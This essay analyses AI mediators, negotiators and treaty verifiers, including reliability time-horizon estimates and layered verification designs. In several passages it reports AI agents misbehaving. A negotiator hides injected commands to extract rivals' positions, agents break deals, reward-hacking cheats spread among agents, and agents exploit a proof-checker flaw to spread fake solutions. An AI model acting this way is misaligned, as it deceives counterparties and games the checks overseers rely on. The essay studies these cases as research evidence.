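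The equal splits leave a strong player unsure whether its opponent is weak or strong. A strong player who is offered an equal split can work out that its opponent has a 3 in 7 chance of being weak. Fighting would bring the player 70 against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, an average of exactly 50, so it has no reason to refuse the offer of 50.

A leak breaks this balance because a strong player who learns that its opponent is weak will fight for 70 instead of accepting 50. If leaks happened in only 10% of the cases where the broker offered an equal split to unequal players, an honest weak player would get about 42.8 on average and would do better by pretending to be strong. If the broker could keep no secrets at all, the best rule would lead to peace 80% of the time. The players could do equally well without a broker by talking honestly and using a public lottery to decide when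 to break off the talks.

A small bias has a similar effect. Suppose strong players find out that the broker offers unequal pairs an equal split 40% of the time instead of 37.5%. They would then get an average of about 50.6 by fighting, so they should reject every equal split. A broker could therefore make the right recommendation in the great majority of cases and still lose its advantage over direct talks.

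Hörner and colleagues also found that, in their model, this mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. Rivals might therefore get the main benefit of binding rulings without meeting the threshold for them. But they would need a broker that keeps secrets and walks out when its rule requires it. Human mediators find it hard to abandon talks that might still succeed. Software could follow the rule exactly, provided both sides could check which program was running.

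### A perfect broker and imperfect people

Casella and colleagues had 72 people, mostly students, play this game with a computer as the broker. The computer followed the published rule without error, favoured nobody and leaked nothing. Weak players were much more honest with the computer than with each other, admitting their weakness 57% of the time compared with 31%. But peace was no more common. Players avoided a fight in 55% of games with the computer, 57% of games in which they talked directly, and 50% of games in which other participants acted as mediators.

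Some weak players still lied, which led to more walkouts. Strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. In theory they should have rejected all of them, because an equal split is no longer good enough for a strong player once anyone is expected to lie. Most players lost little by departing from the ideal strategy, so they had little reason to learn it. Governments might do better, because they have more at stake and more time to study the rule. But the experiment shows that a broker's reliability is not enough if the parties doubt each other's honesty.

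### Trials of AI mediators and negotiators

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine of 2024, only suggested terms. It used two language models, one to write statements that a group might agree on and one to predict how much each member would like them. Members criticised the drafts and the system revised them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes the work as a large British study in which the system outperformed human mediators. A 56% preference is a modest lead, but it is more than enough when people can ignore bad drafts.

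The participants were discussing public questions, with no treaty at stake and little reason to deceive the AI. A follow-up involving the same researchers, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), lists open questions: how strategic behaviour would affect the results, how to protect the system and its users' privacy, and whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. A broker between rivals would face these problems. Critics also doubt that agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the philosopher Volpe thinks that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves.

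*Habermolt* gives each person an AI representative to deliberate on their behalf, because most people don't have time to read and reply themselves. These representatives are delegates, not brokers, but trials of delegates show how AI negotiators behave when interests conflict.

In the largest trial, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the negotiators. The agent that won the most for itself hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, then used that information to press for better terms. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with, which kept it from winning overall. The overall winner prepared thoroughly, protected its plans from this kind of attack and reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

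All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. Newer models resist hidden commands better but are not immune. GPT-6 Sol has a 2.87% failure rate against instructions hidden in material it reads. If that rate also applied to negotiations, 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of extracting a secret. A successful attack on a neutral broker could expose every side's position, while one on a delegate exposes only one side's.

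An AI agent that reaches a deal may not keep it. In a conquest game described in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), AI agents followed through on about 70% of their deals, slightly more than the 65% for human players. Agents told to negotiate aggressively were more deceptive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and then breaks its word when the stakes are highest. A long record of small, honest deals is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a large one.

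AI agents have also completed real deals without human approval. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Because errors like this do little harm, agents can be allowed to commit people automatically when trading used goods, but not when negotiating treaties, where errors can be far more serious.

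### AI arbitration and Forethought's sketches

Arbitration services are starting with disputes in which errors are limited and people can correct them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft before it becomes a ruling, so the AI comes closer to suggesting terms than to issuing a binding decision.

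Forethought's 2026 sketch of AI arbitration would give the AI more authority. The parties agree in their contract to use it and confirm that it has understood the terms. If a dispute arises, the AI collects documents, interviews both sides, considers how people with different viewpoints would judge the case and explains its decision. It could then release money held in a shared account, which would combine a ruling with an automatic commitment. A losing party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and could ultimately go to court.

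Forethought names three obstacles. AI may lack the judgment for high-stakes cases, it cannot yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and nobody can yet prove that it is as fair and neutral as the full version requires. States face a further problem because they often have no higher court to correct errors or enforce rulings.

Forethought lists its proposals roughly from most to least achievable with present technology, and the order largely matches the thresholds above. Helping a group find common ground comes first and seems fairly feasible. Next comes automated negotiation, in which a neutral system receives both sides' secrets, followed by arbitration. Confidential monitoring, which is a verifier's job, comes last. Forethought suggests starting with low-stakes uses, such as office decisions for negotiation and audits of companies' finances or supply chains for monitoring.

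Its sketch of automated negotiation also concedes that under any broker design, parties will sometimes gain by lying. Even a broker in sealed hardware that answers only "deal" or "no deal" can leak secrets. If a party could keep submitting false positions, ten answers would narrow its rival's limit to about a thousandth of the possible range. The broker would have to restrict how often each side can ask, or hold the parties to what they submit.

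Forethought warns that better coordination could also help companies fix prices or collude against the public, criminals organise, and small groups plot coups. A broker that lets a weak state admit its weakness in confidence would also let a conspirator find out, without risking exposure, who else might join. Conspirators also need a broker that keeps secrets, but they may need less protection from each other than hostile states do, so the harmful use could become practical before brokering between such states does. Forethought still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm, and wants developers to choose those deliberately.

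### When people ratify the result

These examples support an objection to the claim that dependable coordination must arrive late. If people approve every agreement before it takes effect, a broker can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. The objection is correct when the broker only makes suggestions. Negotiators can ask for twenty drafts and keep the best, just as an attacker can make twenty attempts and keep the one that works. Current AI can already do this, so this role has no coordination lag.

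The objection depends on people recognising a bad deal. Suppose the loss from accepting a bad deal is 99 times the gain from accepting a good one. If reviewers approved one in every 1,000 bad drafts, the broker would need a success rate of about 10%, rather than 1%. If they approved one in every 100, it would need about 50%.

*Project Deal* suggests that people represented by a weaker model can easily miss the disadvantage. In two versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model. On average, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Employees nevertheless rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred those with the weaker one, which is close to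 what chance would produce. Diplomats would examine a treaty much more closely, but a treaty is also much harder to assess than the price of a used bicycle.

Keeping people in charge can also lose much of the AI's benefit. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the game, an AI could recommend moves, comment on the player's own plan or act for the player. Groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the possible gains in an earlier study. Access to an AI that acted for players raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for recommendations and 2.6 for comments. Players often changed or ignored the AI's advice and made cautious trades instead. Even so, 44% said they would choose the AI that recommended moves if they played again, and only 19% would choose the one that acted for them.

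The 8.4-point gain was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help. Players had only 60 seconds per turn, and waiting for the AI took about ten of them, which made its advice harder to use. Governments would have weeks to consider a draft, but they might still reject good terms out of caution, particularly if the terms came from an AI that their rival also used.

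Hörner and colleagues' mediator collects secrets from both sides, which an adviser cannot do if it sees only what they are willing to show each other. Once an adviser collects secrets, its most damaging error is to leak them. Ratification does not protect the parties from that error, because refusing to sign a treaty does not undo a leak. Ratification also does not solve Fearon's commitment problem. A government that expects its rival to break the agreement in secret will not sign just because the draft is better, and it will still need a verifier.

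## How many months or years the gap adds

A government that will not sign an agreement without a dependable AI verifier has to wait until AI is reliable enough to be one. Time horizons give a rough estimate of how long that might take after the first usable attack tools appear.

Suppose an AI completes 16-hour tasks half the time but reaches 99% only on tasks of 15 minutes. Its 99% horizon has to double six times to reach 16 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that will take about 22 months. In general,

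lag = *D* × log₂ *R*

where *D* is the doubling time and *R* is the 50% horizon divided by the horizon at the higher success rate. The formula assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, so that *R* stays constant. It also treats 50% as good enough for an attack, and assumes that the attack and the verification would take a human expert equally long.

### How fast horizons grow

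METR first estimated, in March 2025, that horizons doubled every seven months. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier revision, reported much the same pace but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed part of the recent speed to growth in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which cannot keep growing as quickly once it takes up a large share of computing spending. A seven-month doubling time is therefore still worth considering.

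The evidence that time horizons grow equally fast at different success rates comes from two rates, 50% and 80%. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) gives METR's original doubling times as 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, give or take about 40 days. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the two doubling times are so close. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found an eight-month doubling time at both rates for hacking tasks in 2025.

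Nobody has measured whether the pattern continues to 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An analysis that Rabanser and colleagues cite found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied those estimates and found that the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, *R* and the lag do not change. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

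### Three curves from 50% to 99.9%

Since the 99% horizon is unknown, estimating the lag requires a curve that relates success to task length. Ord's 2025 essay proposed the simplest such curve, a constant *hazard rate*, where the AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would take. Under this assumption, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

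Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The Weibull has an extra parameter, *k*, which is below 1 if the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. An AI with *k* below 1 fails disproportionately often near the start of a task, so shortening the task removes less of the risk, and the task has to be much shorter before the AI reaches 99% success.

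METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, in which a parameter *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *p* is the required success rate, the three curves give

constant hazard: *R* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

Weibull: *R* = (ln 0.5 / ln *p*)^(1/*k*)

log-logistic: *R* = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

The table shows the wait between a 50% success rate and each higher rate, calculated with these formulas. It uses *k* = 0.6 and *β* = 1, which is close to METR's fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

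| Curve | Success rate needed | Doublings | Lag if *D* is 3.6 months | Lag if *D* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 80% | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Constant hazard | 99% | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Constant hazard | 99.9% | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |
| Log-logistic | 80% | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Log-logistic | 99% | 6.6 | 24 months | 46 months |
| Log-logistic | 99.9% | 10.0 | 36 months | 70 months |
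| Weibull | 80% | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Weibull | 99% | 10.2 | 37 months | 71 months |
| Weibull | 99.9% | 15.7 | 57 months | 110 months |

At 80% reliability, the choice of curve changes the lag by only a few months. At 99%, the estimates range from about two to six years, and at 99.9% from about three to nine. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 12 months at the faster pace under the first two curves, and 20 months under the Weibull.

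### Why the data cannot settle on a curve

Ord points out that the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is only one-twentieth as long as the one from the log-logistic fit, and that the data are not enough to tell which is right. A twentyfold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the faster pace. (The round parameter values in the table give a twelvefold difference.) The two curves nearly coincide at intermediate success rates, where most of the information is. When METR tested both curves on results not used in the fitting, they predicted those results about equally well.

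Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance of the data, but it gives strange results for people. Their *k* is about 0.37, and they completed about half of METR's original tasks that took around an hour and a half. This implies that people reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. The curve must be wrong for people when extended that far, and it may be wrong for AI too. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with about ten minutes under a constant hazard.

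The steepness of a curve can matter as much as its type. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. This implies a *β* of about 0.6 instead of 1, which raises the log-logistic lag at 99% from 24 months to 40. Occasional failures on very easy tasks explain much of the difference. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which would reduce the lag to about 26 months. METR found that a single slope shared by all models best predicted the held-back results. For Opus 4.6, that slope gives a lag of roughly 28 months.

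Someone who wants to know whether an AI can handle a day-long software project can reasonably disregard a few failures on two-minute tasks, but a treaty verifier can't, because a 99% standard is meant to exclude such failures.

METR also tried a curve on which AI fails at least 1 run in 200, however easy the task. It chose this rate partly because some research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks about that often. This curve predicted the held-back results about as well as most of the others, but it rules out 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks. If this curve is right, longer horizons alone would never produce a 99.9% reliable verifier, and developers would have to find and remove the cause of the remaining failures.

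### Whether reliability keeps pace

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues seems to contradict the assumption of equal growth. It covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and their overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of development. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and handling files. Over 24 months, a 99% horizon that doubled every seven months would have grown elevenfold, and one that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown a hundredfold.

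But the study's consistency score can stay flat while the 99% horizon grows. For a task that a model solves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an older model solves an easy task half the time and never solves a hard one. Its scores are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. A newer model always solves the easy task and solves the hard one half the time, so its scores are 1 and 0, which also average 0.5. The average is unchanged even though the newer model has become dependable on the easy task. If the horizons at every success rate grew equally, the score would also stay flat for as long as the benchmark still had tasks that were hard for the models.

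Other results in the study are harder to reconcile with steady progress. Rewording the instructions still changed many models' results, though the newest models did modestly better. On GAIA, some of the most recent models had become worse at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. That would handicap an AI verifier, which could otherwise pass its doubtful cases to human inspectors. However, the models' stated confidence came to match their average success rate much more closely.

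The study covers two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each. It gives good reason to doubt that AI will automatically become dependable as average scores rise, but it doesn't measure how fast 99% horizons grow.

### Success rates inside AI companies

Figures from real work allow an estimate that doesn't depend on METR's tasks or doubling time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

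On a log-logistic curve, the odds of success multiply by a constant factor each month. OpenAI's figures correspond to odds of 0.30 in March and 0.85 in October, a factor of 2.85 in seven months. Going from 50% to 99% raises the odds from 1 to 99, which would take 31 months at that rate. On a constant-hazard or Weibull curve, −ln *p* changes by a constant factor each month instead, and the same step would take 46 months. Neither result depends on *β* or *k*, and both lie within the range in the table.

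Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and the tasks may have changed between them. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, the success rate would understate their progress. The rate also varied by type of work, from 25% (writing code that serves models to users) to 79% (monitoring training runs). Monitoring is closer to a verifier's job, but a verifier may face people trying to hide a training run, and the agents at OpenAI presumably did not.

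Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures discredit forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam estimated models' METR horizons from general benchmark scores, then compared them with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

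A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay attack tools and verifiers equally, leaving the lag between them unchanged. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If so, the table's seven-month column, or an even slower pace, is the better guide.

Naam also addresses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would shorten horizons at high success rates far more than at 50%. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and could never reach 99%. Part of the apparent unreliability might therefore come from the tasks people assign.

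### Work without quick feedback

The lag would also grow if AI improved faster at attacking than at verifying. Hacking gives quick feedback that developers can use to train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

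METR's November update included some tasks that lack a quick and clear measure of success, which makes it harder to train models on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

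Treaty verification includes some work that is easy to check and some that is hard to check. Engineers can forge thousands of computer logs and train a model to spot them, because they know which logs are fake. Deciding whether an ambiguous project breaks the spirit of an agreement is more like judging an argument, and the answer may stay in dispute for years.

Suppose the 50% horizon for attacks doubles every 3.6 months, while the 99% horizon for verification starts 6.1 doublings behind and doubles every seven months. If AI can carry out an attack half the time today, it would reach 99% reliability on verification tasks of the same length 43 months later, compared with 22 months if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months. For an attack that becomes possible a year from now, the gap would be 7.7 doublings and the lag 54 months. The lag keeps growing as long as the attack horizon doubles faster,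 so delaying the attack would not by itself let verification catch up.

Naam's comparison suggests that the lag would also grow if attacks resembled benchmark tasks while verification resembled messy office work. A 33-fold difference in horizons would then add five doublings, or 18 months at the faster pace. Hacking a guarded network is messy too, so the true difference is probably smaller.

### Comparing AI with people

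One objection to this calculation is that a fixed threshold can make AI look far behind when it has already caught up with the people who would otherwise do the job, since people don't reach 99% on long tasks either. In METR's original data, the human success rate was about 50% for tasks of an hour and a half and above 20% for tasks of 12 hours. An AI that completed a quarter of the 12-hour tasks would therefore have been roughly as good as those people, though years away from meeting a 99% standard.

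However, METR's participants are a weak stand-in for treaty inspectors. METR asks them to work as quickly as possible and says they know less about each task than a professional would in an ordinary job. Inspectors work in teams, check each other's findings and can take weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 90% detection level is a better human standard. Going from 50% to 90% reliability takes 10 to 16 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 19 to 32 months if it is seven months. That is about half as long as going from 50% to 99%.

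Governments may still demand more reliability from an AI than from a human inspector, because a hundred copies of one model are likely to miss the same violations, while a hundred inspectors who each miss 10% will tend to miss different ones.

### Unequal tasks and lower thresholds

The verification task may be much shorter or longer than the attack. If a human expert would need a time *V* for the verification and *A* for the attack, the lag becomes

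lag = *D* × (log₂ *R* + log₂(*V*/*A*))

The next table assumes a 20-hour attack (like the AI Security Institute's simulated company break-in), a verifier that has to be right 99% of the time, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. A negative lag means the verifier is ready first.

| Length of the verification task | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −3 months | −1 month | 12 months |
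| 1 hour | 6 months | 8 months | 21 months |
| 20 hours | 22 months | 24 months | 37 months |
| 160 hours | 33 months | 35 months | 47 months |

METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The same would apply to checking 1,000 sites independently, so a large inspection programme is not necessarily a long task. But a 90% chance of no error across all 1,000 sites requires about 99.99% accuracy per verdict. Reaching that would take about two years longer than reaching 99% under the first two curves, and more than three years longer under the Weibull.

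Splitting a job into very short checks may also help less than the table suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cutting a check from 30 minutes to 3 would therefore make it only slightly easier.

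The wait could be shorter for some jobs. They also found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure at a given task length therefore comes from particular tasks that a model cannot do, like those GPT-5 always failed in METR's tests. A verifier needs to do only a few kinds of task. Once developers fix the problem that makes it fail at one of them, its success rate on that kind could rise from near zero to near 100% much faster than the curves imply. It could equally keep failing at one kind while average horizons grow.

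Many attacks are worth attempting at success rates well below 50%. Assuming 3.6-month doublings, an attack that needs only a 5% success rate becomes usable earlier than one that needs 50%, by 8 months under a constant hazard, 13 under the Weibull and 15 under the log-logistic. The wait from then until a verifier reaches 99% reliability on tasks of the same length is 30 to 49 months. For attacks that must also succeed 99% of the time, such as a disarming first strike, the same calculation gives no lag.

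Faster progress would reduce every figure. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the wait from 50% to 99% reliability would fall from 22 months to 17 under a constant hazard, and from 37 months to 24 under the Weibull. The time rival governments need to build joint trust in a verifier would probably not shrink as much.

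These numbers illustrate how a reliability requirement causes a delay, but they are not a forecast of when treaties can depend on AI. For ordinary software tasks of equal length, a reasonable central range for the delay between 50% and 99% reliability is two to four years, since it includes the estimates from OpenAI's figures and all three curves at the faster pace. The failures in METR's data are accidental, whereas a treaty verifier faces people who look for its mistakes, and it may not get better at resisting them as time horizons lengthen.

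Rivals can work on reliability, robustness and auditability at the same time, so the lag is the time the slowest of the three takes. If a verifier became 99% reliable in two years but neither side could audit it for four, the lag would be four years. A shorter doubling time would not reduce the lag unless it also made the verifier auditable sooner.

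## Arrangements that let less reliable AI support agreements

Governments can design an agreement in which an AI verifier that is right 80% of the time is good enough, so they do not have to wait for one that is right 99% of the time. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the three curves in the previous section imply that AI will reach 80% reliability 16 to 27 months before it reaches 99%.

### Independent layers

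Suppose three checks each miss 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of violations escape all three. If they all miss the same violations, 20% escape, and the second and third checks add nothing. Even a small overlap raises the combined miss rate substantially, to about 5.4% if all three checks miss the same 1 violation in 20 and their other errors are independent.

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of methods that can answer four questions:

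- Did the declared AI work happen as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Are known data centers doing any undeclared work?
- Are there hidden data centers?

A layer adds no protection against forms of cheating it doesn't check for. If three layers check the declared work but only one looks for hidden data centers, a cheater will build a hidden data center and face only one check. The table shows the report's six layers. The readiness estimates for whistleblowers and interviews come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

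| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of what it ran | Hackers have often broken such features, and makers can rarely repair a flawed chip | Early versions exist, but replacing insecure chips could take years |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Pilot stage |
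| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers repeat samples of the work | Small violations fit inside the margin of error | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Loyal or frightened staff may keep quiet | Under a year |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well | Under a year |
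| National intelligence | Each state looks for violations with its own spies and equipment | Other states cannot easily check the evidence | In use already |

Some of the layers share weaknesses, although Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. A small, loyal team, for example, could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. A safer set of three layers would rely on chips, separate devices and people, since an engineer with a conscience is unlikely to miss the same violations as an AI that reads logs.

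The human layers work best when a violation needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would fall to 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could weaken these layers by reducing the number of people involved.

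More layers can also cause more false alarms. The next table assumes three independent checks that each miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of compliant cases.

| Flags needed to raise an alarm | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The 0.8% miss rate therefore comes with nearly three times as many false alarms as a single check. Governments can tolerate this if one flag leads to an inquiry rather than an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site, then seek more access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some of its AI chips during the inquiry. Partial penalties for doubtful cases would discourage a state from splitting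 one large violation into many ambiguous ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found that most of the technical methods were then years from use, but physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras, while chips that securely report their own location need further development. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the results, including failures.

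### How AI errors become correlated

AI checkers can lose their independence by seeing each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

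When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission get accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If three AI inspectors each had a 7% chance of taking a forbidden shortcut and acted independently, all three would take it in about 1 case in 2,900. If the second and third saw the first take it without being penalized, and each then copied it 94% of the time, all three would take it in about 1 case in 16.

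Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings helped more. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

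The effect also depended on the model and its memory. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents running another model, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

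These results favour using different models as inspectors, erasing their memory between cases, and having each record its verdict before it sees the others'. The experiments covered only programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often an inspector would start cheating. Separating inspectors also cannot remove errors that come from training, so two isolated copies of a model may both misread the same log. Anderson similarly warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies, and that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

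### Answers that a simple program can check

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if a reliable program can check its answers. Mathematicians already work this way with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small trusted core checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the proof in advance. If an AI writes a valid proof 1% of the time, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one, and the core rejects the invalid ones. This lets the verifier retry easily, an advantage that attackers also have.

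Automated proof checking helps people who have no other reason to trust each other. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians who have never met filling in parts of the same proof. In 2026 Anthropic reported a new mathematical result by Claude, with a Lean version that passed the standard validation tool. Two of the company's mathematicians also examined the work.

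The method also works for software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated a compression program into the language and proved it correct for every possible input. A treaty's inspection software could come with a proof of this kind, but other treaty questions are harder to put in a form that a program can check:

| Treaty question | Can a program check the answer? |
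|---|---|
| Can the inspection software release anything except "yes" or "no"? | Yes, if the hardware works as described |
| Did the agreed program reach this verdict from these records? | Yes, by checking a cryptographic proof or running the program again |
| Does the declared work account for all the computing that the meters recorded? | Partly; it can do the sums but cannot tell whether the meters are honest |
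| Are the records genuine? | No; inspectors need evidence from outside |
| Are there any hidden data centers? | No, but inspectors can check a suspected site |
| Does improving an old model count as training a new one? | No; the parties have to agree on a rule |

Violations are often easier to verify than compliance. If an AI flags 100 suspicious buildings and is wrong about 95 of them, inspectors who check all 100 by satellite or in person will still find five hidden data centers. But even many such searches can't prove that there are no others.

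The checker has to be sound. In a Google DeepMind study described by tbreak, a technology news site, 100 AI agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in a lightweight proof checker, and fake solutions to all the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Some agents audited the fakes and complained without human prompting.

Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the parties intended. The noze company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that an error in translating intent into a formal statement causes no visible failure and yields a true theorem about the wrong thing. For a treaty, lawyers and engineers from both sides would have to agree on the translation before any proof could help.

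Computer-checked proofs are already possible for ordinary software. Proofs that an AI system will stay within agreed safety limits are much further off, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put them 3 to 15 years away. That estimate predates the 2026 advances in AI proof-writing, so the wait may be shorter.

### Human review and separate national systems

People can check an AI's findings without trusting the AI, but this does little to catch the violations it missed unless they also recheck cases it cleared. If the AI misses 20% of violations, inspectors who recognise 90% of the violations they review would have to recheck 56% of the cleared cases to cut the miss rate to 10%.

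Rechecking exposes more secrets. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from giving human auditors only a yes or no to giving them everything. An intermediate option is to give auditors a fixed amount of detail, such as which part of a declaration deserves a closer look.

The two governments could also avoid sharing a verifier. *If you can't trust then verify* describes the Glass Perimeter, a design based on a draft by Naci Cankaya, in which each side uses its own computers to examine the same evidence. In a data center that runs finished AI models, it would work as follows:

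1. Optical splitters, which contain no electronics, copy the data entering and leaving the building.
2. The inspecting state's computer makes a fingerprint of each output. The owner checks that only the fingerprint leaves.
3. The inspecting state chooses which outputs to audit. In a sealed room, each side's computer repeats the calculation and compares the result with the fingerprint.
4. The inspecting state's computer judges whether the work was allowed and sends out only a signed verdict.

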